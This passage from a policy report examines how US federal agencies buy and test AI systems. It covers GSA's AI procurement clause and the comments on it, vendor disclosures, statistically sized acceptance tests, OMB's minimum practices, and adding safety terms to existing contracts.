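Notice is therefore clearly due if the developer replaced the model, and probably due if the reseller knows that the model now gives five times as many dangerous answers. If the developer retuned the model and nobody measured the effect, the agency will probably learn of the change only from its own tests. The agency could make it clearer when notice is due by writing a threshold into its order, for example by requiring notice whenever refusals on a named test fall by two percentage points.

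### Who commented and what they obtained

GSA took comments on the March draft until 3 April. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that the draft would undermine its own objectives and President Trump's AI policy. The Coalition for Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) to the draft's scope, its cost and its rule that suppliers are responsible for other companies' AI.

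The second round of comments ran from 17 June to 3 August and drew more than 75. At a public session on 14 July, GSA officials asked speakers to suggest specific changes that the agency could act on, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the June text was better than the first but still needed reform.

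Several requests closely match the final text. Nvidia wrote that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA replaced the June revision's four supply-chain roles with a test of whether a subcontractor handles government data. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), BSA asked for a standard of reasonable efforts, which GSA adopted for factual accuracy. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University proposed a test for when records of AI use reveal how the government works, and the clause now contains a similar definition.

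The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) also objected to the neutrality language in a joint letter. Their objections help to explain why civil-society groups welcomed a text that companies had also wanted GSA to narrow.

The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the June duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC 2026). Anyone can download these models' weights, so a contractor may have no agreement with the developer to which it could add a new duty. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to exempt open-source developers. The final text exempts fully open models, whose code, data and weights are all public, and other open-source components, but only from the terms on foreign origin and control. Models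 whose weights alone are public do not qualify.

Other requests failed or had limited effect. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors do not own the models they sell. GSA softened the duty to vet subcontractors to "best efforts" but left the prime contractor responsible for carrying out the clause. PSC wanted a phased introduction, but GSA allowed three weeks between issuing the clause and requiring it in new solicitations. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal.

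A GSA spokesperson told Will that the revised clause reflected the engagement, but the match between requests and changes does not prove that each comment caused a change. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that GSA's memo dates the approval of this part of its rules to July, but comments were open until 3 August.

### Did the narrowing help?

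The case for the final text is that the March draft required things many suppliers could not deliver. The draft prohibited any AI component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Commercial software often contains open-source code from several countries, so a literal reading could have excluded a large share of the market. The draft also held resellers responsible for developers they did not control. If few companies can honestly sign a clause, agencies are left with fewer suppliers, or with suppliers who make promises they cannot keep.

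CDT, which does not sell AI to the government, called the final version a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

One objection to narrowing the clause is that it no longer covers some systems whose errors could harm the public. For example, a contractor might run a call centre for a benefits agency and use its own LLM to summarise calls for its staff. If the government neither buys nor has access to that LLM, and the LLM processes government data only incidentally, the clause does not apply unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise. A wrong summary could still harm a caller. Legal 500 notes that the contractor's other duties to protect government information continue,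 but those duties need not include human oversight or notice of weaker guardrails.

Agencies also lost a direct claim to logs and metadata. The March draft counted these as government data, which the government owned. The final text excludes them from the definition of the model's outputs, according to Mondaq. The required audit trail and the protection for records that reveal how the government works partly make up for this, but an investigator may still need technical logs that belong to the supplier.

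On balance, the trade was reasonable for LLMs that agencies buy directly. The ban on refusals endangered safety, so removing it was a gain. Little of the neutrality language that GSA cut would have prevented harm. The more serious losses are that the clause excludes AI other than LLMs and leaves a gap for developers who do not handle government data. GSA could close that gap without restoring the March draft, by requiring suppliers to obtain safety information about a model before they sell it.

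### What the clause leaves out

Published accounts of the final clause describe no duty to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The government's right to test for "safety" is broad enough to cover such tests, but the government is not required to run them.

Those accounts also don't mention a pass mark. An agency can measure refusals, errors or bias, but it has to decide for itself which results are unacceptable. The clause also leaves the agency to decide when a person must review an output. For software that matches faces or scores claims without an LLM, agencies have to rely on OMB's general purchasing memorandum and their own terms.

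GSA planned to add the clause to its Federal Supply Schedule on 6 November 2026, according to Wiley. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comments but had not announced a date when it issued the clause. By 28 October, nine days after the clause took effect, there appeared to be no public report of a rulemaking proposal or of a contract containing the final text.

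## Testing vendors' claims before award and monitoring systems afterwards

An agency whose contract lets it test an AI system, as GSA's clause does, still has to decide what to measure, how many cases to use and which results to reject. Officials learn most by running a system on their own cases, but they usually start with the supplier's written description of it.

### What suppliers disclose

Many US state and local governments ask suppliers to complete the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and governance. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, designed the form and keeps a searchable registry of the answers. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete.

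*Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled their disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure and 3 substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten public officials.

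Suppliers were best at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one, and seven included a substantive answer. On performance, 21 forms contained no results, although 18 of those included a measure such as accuracy by name.

When forms did report results, those results were often hard to use. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat them. When asked about performance, some suppliers reported the staff time their product saved, which does not measure how often its answers were wrong.

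The interviews help explain the gaps. Suppliers feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records requests, and many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Some also saw the form as a chance to advertise.

These suppliers had all joined a voluntary transparency scheme, so firms outside it may disclose even less. But a supplier may reveal more in a confidential bid than on a form its rivals can read. The study measured how informative the answers were, not whether they were true. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that officials should use FactSheets to start a conversation and rely on audits, pilots or tests to judge quality. The model cards that federal agencies now request probably have the same weakness, because suppliers write them too.

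### Tests before award

Under M-25-22, OMB's purchasing memorandum, agencies must test proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" when they evaluate bids, and should consider building a test environment on their own networks.

For independent evaluations under a contract, OMB requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves. The data should closely resemble real cases, and the supplier should not have access to it. Keeping the data from the supplier is difficult when the supplier hosts the model, because every test case passes through its servers. M-25-21, the companion memorandum on using AI, lets an agency that cannot inspect a model give evaluation data to the supplier and collect the results. The agency can still withhold the correct answers, write new cases for the next test and forbid the supplier to retain the old ones.

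The test cases also need to come from the places where the agency will use the system. FEMA bought a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. FEMA officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and that they expected more errors on images from regions missing from its training data. A test on images from one region would not have shown how the model performed elsewhere.

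A system also has to improve on what the agency already uses. In January 2023, VA retired its tool for finding signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses. The tool had not yet entered production, and officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost.

An agency can compare suppliers by giving several of them small contracts before it commits to a large one, as the managers of Project Maven did. The agency pays for some work it will not use, but it sees how each system performs before depending on any of them.

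Test results affect the award only if the solicitation gives them enough weight. Suppose safety is worth 20 points out of 100. A bidder with 5 points for safety and 75 for everything else scores 80, which beats a bidder with 18 for safety and 60 for everything else. If the agency considers some results unacceptable at any price, it should set a minimum result that every bidder must meet, instead of only counting results toward the total.

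### Making "human oversight" testable

Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose a way to write requirements that a buyer can check. They sort the requirements into five groups:

- transparency and explanation;
- human oversight and control;
- users' competence and mental workload;
- accountability and traceability;
- predictable behaviour when the system changes.

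In one proposed scheme, a buyer turns a principle into a requirement for how people and the system interact, and then into a procurement clause. The clause can set a mandatory minimum, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition for accepting the finished system. For example, the principle of human agency could become a clause requiring that an official can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The scheme covers six phases, from assessing needs to monitoring the system in operation. It comes from a review of earlier research, and the researchers have not yet tested it on real purchases.

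IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also sets out a process for public bodies that buy AI and automated decision systems. It covers defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating proposed systems, contracting and monitoring. The buyer still has to choose the thresholds for its own system.

In an invented example, a benefits agency buys software that recommends whether to grant or refuse claims. The draft contract requires the supplier only to "ensure human oversight". The supplier could meet that requirement with a screen that shows each recommendation above an "approve" button. The agency replaces the requirement with three duties.

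| Duty | Measure | Threshold | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official reviews each refusal before it takes effect | Share of refusals that take effect without a recorded review | Below 1 percent | No such refusal in 299 test cases |
| An official can override any recommendation | Share of overrides that fail or leave no record | Below 1 percent | No failure in 299 attempted overrides |
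| The review catches mistakes | Share of wrong refusals that reviewers approve | Below 10 percent | Reviewers approve at most 12 of 200 wrong refusals planted among ordinary cases |

#### How many cases a test needs

If 1 percent of refusals bypass review, each test case has a 99 percent chance of showing no bypass, and the chance that *n* cases all show none is 0.99 to the power *n*. For 100 cases that chance is 37 percent, so finding no bypass would be weak evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. For 299 cases it is just under 5 percent, so an agency that finds no bypass in 299 cases can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent.

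To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below a limit *p*, a buyer needs *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) test cases with no errors, or roughly 3 divided by *p*. A 5 percent limit requires 59 such cases, and a 0.1 percent limit requires 2,995.

A test that allows no failures will also reject some good systems. A system with a true bypass rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one bypass in 299 cases. The agency could run 473 cases and allow one bypass, which gives the same 95 percent confidence but cuts the chance of rejecting this system to about 8 percent.

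Reviewers will make some mistakes, so the third test has to allow for them. If they really approved 10 percent of wrong refusals, the agency would expect 20 such mistakes in 200 planted cases. It would have a 3.2 percent chance of seeing 12 or fewer and a 5.7 percent chance of seeing 13 or fewer. The pass mark is therefore 12 mistakes, or 6 percent, although the contract's limit is 10 percent. The agency could set a pass mark closer to the limit if it tested more cases.

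These figures assume that the agency draws its test cases at random from the kind of claims it handles. If 30 of the 299 cases were paper claims and none of those bypassed review, the agency could conclude only that fewer than about 10 percent of paper claims would bypass review.

The third test also measures the agency's own staff, who may approve wrong refusals because the screen hides the evidence or because they have too little time. The supplier can fix the screen but not the lack of time, so the contract should hold it responsible only for what it controls. The agency could test two screen designs with the same reviewers to see how much the design matters.

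### Monitoring after award

An agency must grant a system an authorisation to operate before launch, but this mainly concerns information security. OMB treats accepting the risks of an AI use as a separate decision, so an authorisation does not show that a claims model gives correct answers.

For checks during the contract, OMB recommends a quality assurance surveillance plan, which typically sets out what officials will check, how and how often. OMB suggests checks every three or six months, depending on the programme. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, but the agency must then oversee them closely and obtain enough detail to verify or reproduce the results where practicable.

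Repeating an acceptance test at each check can cause false alarms. If the benefits agency ran its 299-case test every quarter, a system with a true bypass rate of 0.1 percent would have about a 70 percent chance of failing at least once a year. Once the system is running, the agency can instead count bypasses in the logs of all real refusals, provided the contract gives it those logs. It would still need planted cases to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes.

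An updated system needs a new test because the earlier results came from a different version. OMB encourages, but does not require, agencies to include contract terms under which a new version must meet performance standards before release, or the supplier must restore the old version if the new one fails to meet them.

Detecting a small decline takes many test requests. Suppose a chatbot refused 98 percent of dangerous requests before an update and 96 percent afterwards. An agency would need to put about 900 requests to each version, using separate samples, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With 100 requests per version, the expected difference is only two refusals, which could easily be due to chance.

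A contract can specify what happens after each test result. If the screen's design causes reviewers to miss 13 to 20 of the 200 planted errors, the benefits agency might give the supplier 30 days to correct the system. If it causes them to miss more than 20, the agency might require a return to the previous version. Without such thresholds, the agency and the supplier would have to argue about whether a poor result breaches the contract. OMB also advises agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would lead them to stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance.

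### The minimum practices for high-impact AI

M-25-21 requires agencies to follow seven practices for high-impact AI, whether they bought the system or built it:

- test it before deployment in ways that reflect expected real-world results;
- complete an impact assessment, which needs a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system and a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
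- monitor it for declining performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The Biden administration's memorandum set out practices similar to those in M-25-21. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. M-25-21 sets no error rates or sample sizes, so one agency can test a system on 30 cases and another on 3,000, and both can report that they tested it.

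An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, or state that it has none. The National Archives plans to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

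Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices to pilots where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or safely stop using the AI. There appears to be no published government-wide count of how many systems complied, received waivers or were stopped. The best evidence comes from the inventories that agencies later updated and from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which asked 28 agencies what they had done.

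| Agency | High-impact uses | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Said it complied; moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | 1 | Said it complied and had paused or ended any use that fell short, without giving a number |
| NASA | 1 | Said it had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed an unfinished independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Listed no appeal process for either |
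| General Services Administration | Not classified by risk | Said it had not had to end any use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Not given | Was still confirming the status of its uses |
| Homeland Security | More than 50, at various stages | Published its risk practices in July |

The entries for NASA, State and the Environmental Protection Agency give reason to doubt a shorter FedScoop item, which listed the first six agencies in the table as having met the requirements. A completed inventory field also shows only that an agency reported a practice, not that its test was adequate.

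There are five identifiable withdrawals, four at VA and one at State, although State said it had decommissioned nothing. FedScoop reports that agencies had retired about 9 percent of all uses in the 2025 inventory, but that figure covers retirements for any reason.

Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices by deciding that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop found that several removed the label around the deadline. According to its article *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the label applied to 59 percent of uses at VA, 36 percent at the Department of Justice and 23 percent at Homeland Security, but only two of nearly 450 at the Department of Health and Human Services. At Homeland Security's rate, Health and Human Services would have had about 100, though the two departments do different work. One use that lost its stricter classification analysed data about the parents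 or guardians of children separated from their families.

Some of these decisions may be correct, but outsiders often cannot check them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier entries on risk management. M-25-21 calls for a public summary justifying such a decision. Homeland Security did explain why it downgraded a visa database, saying that officers use it as a search tool and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision.

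M-25-21 presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies could check whether this holds for a given system by measuring how often officials depart from its recommendations, especially wrong ones. If officials almost never do, the output may well be a principal basis for the decision, even though a person signs it.

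### Testing by USAi and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

GSA's USAi platform gives federal agencies access to generative AI models from several companies. GSA officials told GAO that they run a set of performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. They also run reliability tests before awarding multi-year USAi contracts.

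These tests are therefore meant to influence purchases, but GAO gives no example of a score that changed an award or kept a model off the platform. The tests it describes measure performance and reliability, so they may not reveal whether a model helps with dangerous requests. A good general score also cannot show that a model handles a particular agency's benefit claims correctly, and GSA officials said high-impact uses need additional testing.

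The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. According to GAO, CAISI intends to work with agencies and companies on security evaluations of AI systems and to develop methods that others can use. GAO does not describe any purchase that depended on a CAISI result.

### Whether agencies have the experts and the tests

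Officials at all five agencies GAO reviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the shortage delayed work on buying a system that detects unusual network activity. NIST officials said no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

The lack of a universal test matters less for a system with one narrow task. A benefits agency needs to know whether the software handles that agency's claims correctly, and experienced caseworkers can supply the right answers. If each case takes them ten minutes, 299 cases take about 50 hours. A statistician can design the test once, and other offices can reuse the design. Agencies can also hire testers, as the Army has done through a test and evaluation contract under Project Linchpin, its programme for shared AI infrastructure.

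Permanent human oversight takes much more staff time than a single test. If officials spend ten minutes reviewing each refusal, 400 refusals a day take about 67 hours, which is the work of about ten officials on seven-hour days. Staff cuts like those that led to the warning Will reported from the Department of Agriculture could therefore make a system fail its oversight requirement even if the software never changed. Before issuing the solicitation, an agency can calculate how many reviewers it would need and decide against the purchase if it cannot supply them.

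The shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle when agencies test for rare failures or test general-purpose models. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 cases without an error, or about 500 hours at the same pace, and the agency may have to repeat the work after each update. Caseworkers also cannot judge whether a model would help someone attack a computer network. Agencies need specialists such as CAISI's for that, but neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 requires agencies to wait for CAISI's results before buying.

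## Adding requirements to contracts and systems already in place

A new AI rule usually applies only to solicitations issued after it takes effect. GSA's clause for LLMs, for example, is mandatory in new GSA solicitations but optional for existing contracts, MeriTalk reports. A system bought in 2024 may therefore run for years without meeting requirements that would apply to a similar system bought today.

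The delay exists because a commercial contract binds both sides, so an agency can rarely add a duty to it on its own. The agency needs either the supplier's consent or an event that lets it decide whether to continue the contract.

| Entry point | When it arises | What the agency needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed modification | At any time | The supplier's consent | The supplier may ask for payment |
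| Option | At the end of each contract period | Consent to the new term before the agency extends | The agency may be unable to do without the system |
| Mass modification | When the owner of a contract vehicle updates its terms | Acceptance by each supplier | Covers only contracts under that vehicle |
| Recompetition | When the contract ends | A new solicitation | May be years away |
| Technology replacement | When the supplier changes the model or product | An existing right to notice, testing or refusal | Gives no leverage without that right |
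| Renewed security authorisation | Every few years, or after a major change | A decision by the authorising official | Does not change the contract |

### Agreed modifications

In many non-commercial contracts, the FAR lets a contracting officer order some changes and pay the supplier's extra costs. The standard federal terms for commercial products and services, which cover much of the AI that agencies buy, allow changes only by written agreement.

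Under GSA's revised acquisition regulation (GSA, 2026), an officer may add a new GSA term to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration". Consideration is the legal term for something of value that each side gives the other. A supplier asked to allow quarterly tests has to provide access and staff time, and perhaps renegotiate with the model's developer. Its bid did not include those costs, so it may ask for a fee. The agency could offer something else, such as a later delivery date, but any fee has to come from its current budget.

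GSA has pushed much harder to change existing contracts for another purpose. On 26 March 2026 President Trump signed an order against what it called racially discriminatory diversity programmes at contractors. GSA's *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (2026) told officers to "make every effort" to add the resulting clause to existing contracts by 24 July. If a supplier refused, officers were to consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs or should end. They could leave out contracts with a final expiry date in 2026.

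GSA could have given its officers a similar instruction for the AI clause, so part of the delay is a policy choice. But AI terms can be harder for a supplier to accept. The diversity clause governs how a company hires, trains and contracts, while the AI clause may require it to build an audit trail into its product. The threat to terminate the contract is also weak if the agency has no replacement system ready.

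A modified contract may contain duties that nobody can enforce yet. GSA, for example, told its officers not to enforce the diversity clause in full until OMB had approved the collection of information.

### Options and mass modifications

The terms of an option are already settled, so an agency cannot impose a new duty by exercising it. The contracting officer must get the supplier's consent to the change before exercising the option. The agency has bargaining power because it can let the contract end.

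In M-26-04, its memorandum on unbiased AI, OMB tells agencies to add the required terms to existing LLM contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they exercise an option that extends the contract.

Officials can still miss the opportunity. FEMA staff had told the supplier of their damage-assessment model that the model had trouble with different types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem. GAO found that FEMA then continued with that supplier for another 12 months. Colleagues in other regions could have used the same contract without learning of the problem. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

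GSA changes Federal Supply Schedule contracts through mass modifications, which offer the same new terms to every supplier on a contract vehicle. According to McCarter & English's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover*, GSA also changes existing contracts when it updates the Schedule's solicitation (a "refresh"), which keeps terms consistent for suppliers at every stage of performance. One such update was due to reach more than 14,000 existing contracts, according to Mondaq's *GSA Announces Plans to Incorporate the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

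Suppliers have 60 days to accept a mass modification, according to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start*. Officers can grant exceptions but rarely do, and GSA can refuse to extend the contract of a supplier that has not accepted. The article argues that 60 days is too short, because a supplier must first list the AI it uses and check its agreements with developers. The objection was strong against the March draft, which covered far more systems. It is weaker now, but a reseller may still need more than 60 days to renegotiate with a large developer.

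A mass modification can also save agencies from having to change each order. GSA said in its instructions on the diversity clause that a change to the main contract would apply to existing and future orders, provided the modification stated this. If GSA uses the same wording for AI, an agency that already orders a chatbot through the Schedule will get the new terms without negotiating them.

The timing of a mass modification depends on GSA. According to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), GSA moved the AI clause from its spring 2026 refresh to the next one. GSA later planned that refresh for 6 November. If suppliers receive the modification that day and have 60 days to accept it, the deadline will be 5 January 2027, ten months after GSA published its first draft.

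### New contracts, new models and security reviews

Recompetition gives the agency the most freedom because the agency writes a new solicitation. But officials must settle the wording well before the old contract ends. If the award takes two years, as VA leaders told GAO it can, an agency that needs a new contract in November 2030 must start by November 2028. It may then have to amend the solicitation to include a rule issued in 2029.

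Suppliers often replace an AI model before the agency's contract ends. Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. Each new model gives the agency a reason to repeat its tests and ask for new documents. In a footnote to M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a supplier adds AI features or components to an LLM under contract.

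An agency can use a model update to add requirements only if it prepared for this in the contract. If the contract lets the agency test a new model before it goes live, the agency can refuse an update that performs worse. Otherwise, the supplier can change the service without taking on any new obligations.

A security review can affect an old system even when its contract stays the same. Agencies have traditionally renewed authorisations to operate every three years, though many now monitor systems continuously. An official who finds an unacceptable weakness can refuse to renew the authorisation, and the agency must then stop using the system or fix it. The supplier has a strong incentive to help fix it because it may otherwise lose the work. However, a system that wrongly denies people benefits could still pass a security review.

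### Two contracts from November 2025

In this invented example, an agency signs two LLM contracts on 16 November 2025, 25 days before OMB issued M-26-04. The first has a one-year term with four one-year options, and the second has a single five-year term.

| Date | One year plus four options | Single five-year term |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | OMB asks for a modification where practicable | Same |
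| November 2026 | Modification due before the first option | No deadline |
| November 2027 | Second option, another chance if the agency missed the first | No deadline |
| 11 December 2027 | M-26-04 expires unless OMB extends it | Same |
| November 2028 and 2029 | Further options, but M-26-04 may no longer apply | No deadline |
| November 2030 | Contract ends | Contract ends |

Both contracts could last until November 2030. The one with options reaches two of OMB's deadlines before M-26-04 expires, while the five-year contract reaches none. The agency could ask the supplier on the five-year contract for a change at any time, but the memorandum could expire before it does so, almost three years before the contract ends.

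A supplier whose contract guarantees only one year's work, with options to extend, may charge more or invest less in the agency's system. An agency that prefers a long term can still provide for new rules. For example, the contract could require both sides to negotiate within 60 days of a new federal AI requirement and set out how they will calculate the price.

### How renewals change a group of contracts

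The table below shows a hypothetical agency with 100 five-year contracts, 20 of which expire each year. The agency replaces each expiring contract with another five-year contract and adds the new requirement only at that point.

| End of year | Every renewal adds the term | Four in five renewals add it | Every renewal adds it for two years, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 32% | 40% |
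| 3 | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 40% |

If officials fail to add the term when a contract is renewed, their next chance comes five years later. If they again added it to four in five of the contracts that lacked it, coverage would reach 96 percent only at the end of year 10. If the policy lapsed after two years, coverage would stay at 40 percent until year 5, then fall to 20 percent in year 6 and zero in year 7 as the early renewals expired. If the contracts had yearly options and the agency used every one to add the term, all 100 contracts could have it within a year.

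If an agency bought more AI, the percentage of its contracts that include the term would rise because the new contracts would include it, but this would not remove any of the old contracts that lack it.

Recent renewals of chatbot deals show why officials might miss the chance to add requirements. GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole government. On 10 September 2026, 18 days before issuing its AI clause, GSA announced a new agreement for ChatGPT. It runs until 31 December 2028 (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its agreement for Claude by one month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

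Google first extended its agreement for Gemini to 15 November (FedScoop, *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). After the clause took effect, Google extended the agreement again, to 28 February 2027 (FedScoop, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

None of these reports mentions the AI clause, so it is unclear whether any of the three agreements includes it. GSA has another chance to add it to the Gemini agreement in February 2027. The next scheduled renewal for ChatGPT is almost two years after that, although GSA could add the clause sooner by modifying the agreement.

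### Project Maven

The Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs the part that picks out potential targets in imagery. Maven shows how a programme that started without AI safety requirements can add them over several contracts.

The early contracts lacked well-defined requirements. This was a particular problem because the team used Agile development, in which programmers deliver software in short cycles and adjust it after each one. Agile depends on the weekly deliveries that officials could not enforce.

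Officials told GAO that they had added more detailed terms on data ownership and data rights to later contracts. Lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff had met for two days to work out which rights the government needed to keep future contracts competitive, but the officials still wanted more training on the clauses. They also brought computer scientists, testers and cybersecurity officials into decisions, and studied past costs to estimate what the system would need over its life.

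Officials are adding measures of model performance for follow-on contracts. These matter for safety because a false detection could contribute to an attack on the wrong people. GAO does not give the error rates that the new contracts allow, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding those contracts are.

Maven's officials could make these changes because they kept awarding new contracts. Under a single ten-year contract, they would have needed the supplier's consent to each change. The changes came mainly from the programme's own experience. OMB's AI memoranda exempt national security systems, which probably include Maven, so they set no deadline for it to add safety terms.

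Leaving detailed requirements out of the early contracts was defensible, because officials in 2017 had little experience of buying such systems and might have fixed the wrong measures in place. But they could have secured the right to test each version and to receive deliveries on a schedule while leaving the performance targets open.

### Old systems under EU and Canadian law

Article 111 of the EU AI Act sets separate rules for systems already in use. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to them, but its duties for high-risk AI generally apply to a system that predates a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and the bodies that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

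AI components of the EU's large databases on borders, asylum and criminal records have a later compliance deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were put into service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Visa Information System, which border and visa officials use to make decisions about travellers.

The general cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to start. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments tied the cut-off to the new starting dates and kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities. On that wording, a benefits system put into service in November 2027 would count as an old system and have 33 months to comply.

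A rule triggered by design changes can discourage improvements. A supplier to private companies could keep an old high-risk system exempt from the duties by avoiding any significant redesign, even one that would make it safer. The 2030 deadline limits this incentive for systems used by public authorities.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the likely impact of software that makes administrative decisions, or helps officials make them, before they launch it. The directive originally applied only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. A department could therefore keep using a system from 2019 without the assessment that an identical system bought in 2021 would need.

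Canada has since used transition periods when adding duties. Amendments that took effect on 24 June 2025 gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line with the new requirements. A transition period gives departments time to update systems the directive already covers, but does not by itself extend the directive to other systems.

OMB required agencies to follow its minimum practices for high-impact AI from 3 April 2026, for both existing and new systems. This deadline did not change suppliers' contracts.

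### Should old systems get more time?

The main argument for a grace period is that it keeps services running. If a benefits agency switched off its claims software because the contract lacked a testing clause, people could wait weeks for money they need for rent. The agency might have no staff trained to process claims by hand, and manual processing also leads to mistakes. A supplier that knows the agency cannot switch to another can also charge more for a change demanded at short notice.

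Cost matters too, especially near the end of a contract. GSA took this into account when it changed other contract terms in February 2025. It told officers to modify contracts "at the next reasonable opportunity" but required no change to those with less than six months left, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues FAR Class Deviations Implementing DEI Requirements*. A similar exemption for AI would save money on systems that an agency is about to retire, but it would do little good if the agency then extended the contract.

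The argument against a long grace period is that the systems it covers may be the riskiest. An old model may have learned from data that no longer resembles current cases. Its developers may have left without documenting how it works, and the agency may have bought it before anyone required tests for errors or bias. Staff may also have come to rely on it so much that they seldom question its results.

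Governments would do better to set deadlines by the harm a system could cause than by its purchase date, because age alone does not prove that a system is dangerous. A simple program that has handled claims for ten years may have well-known faults, while a new LLM may fail in ways nobody has seen. There appears to be no public dataset comparing the failure rates of old and new government AI systems.

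The length of the grace period should also depend on the duty. An agency can start recording failures and reviewing refusals of benefits within weeks, often without changing the supplier's contract. It can usually test the system on past cases within a few months if it has access to the system and the records. Rebuilding software to produce an audit trail may take a year or more, which justifies a longer deadline. If the early tests show serious harm, the agency should limit or stop its use of the system at once, even if the grace period has not ended.

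## How budget cycles delay or block safety work

In the United States, a contracting officer can sometimes negotiate a new testing requirement within weeks but cannot commit funds that Congress has not provided. Getting new money for a specific purpose takes more than a year, even when every step happens on time.

### From a request to a payment

The US fiscal year takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2028 begins on 1 October 2027. Programme offices start estimating their costs for that year in spring 2026, and agency leaders choose which requests to put forward.

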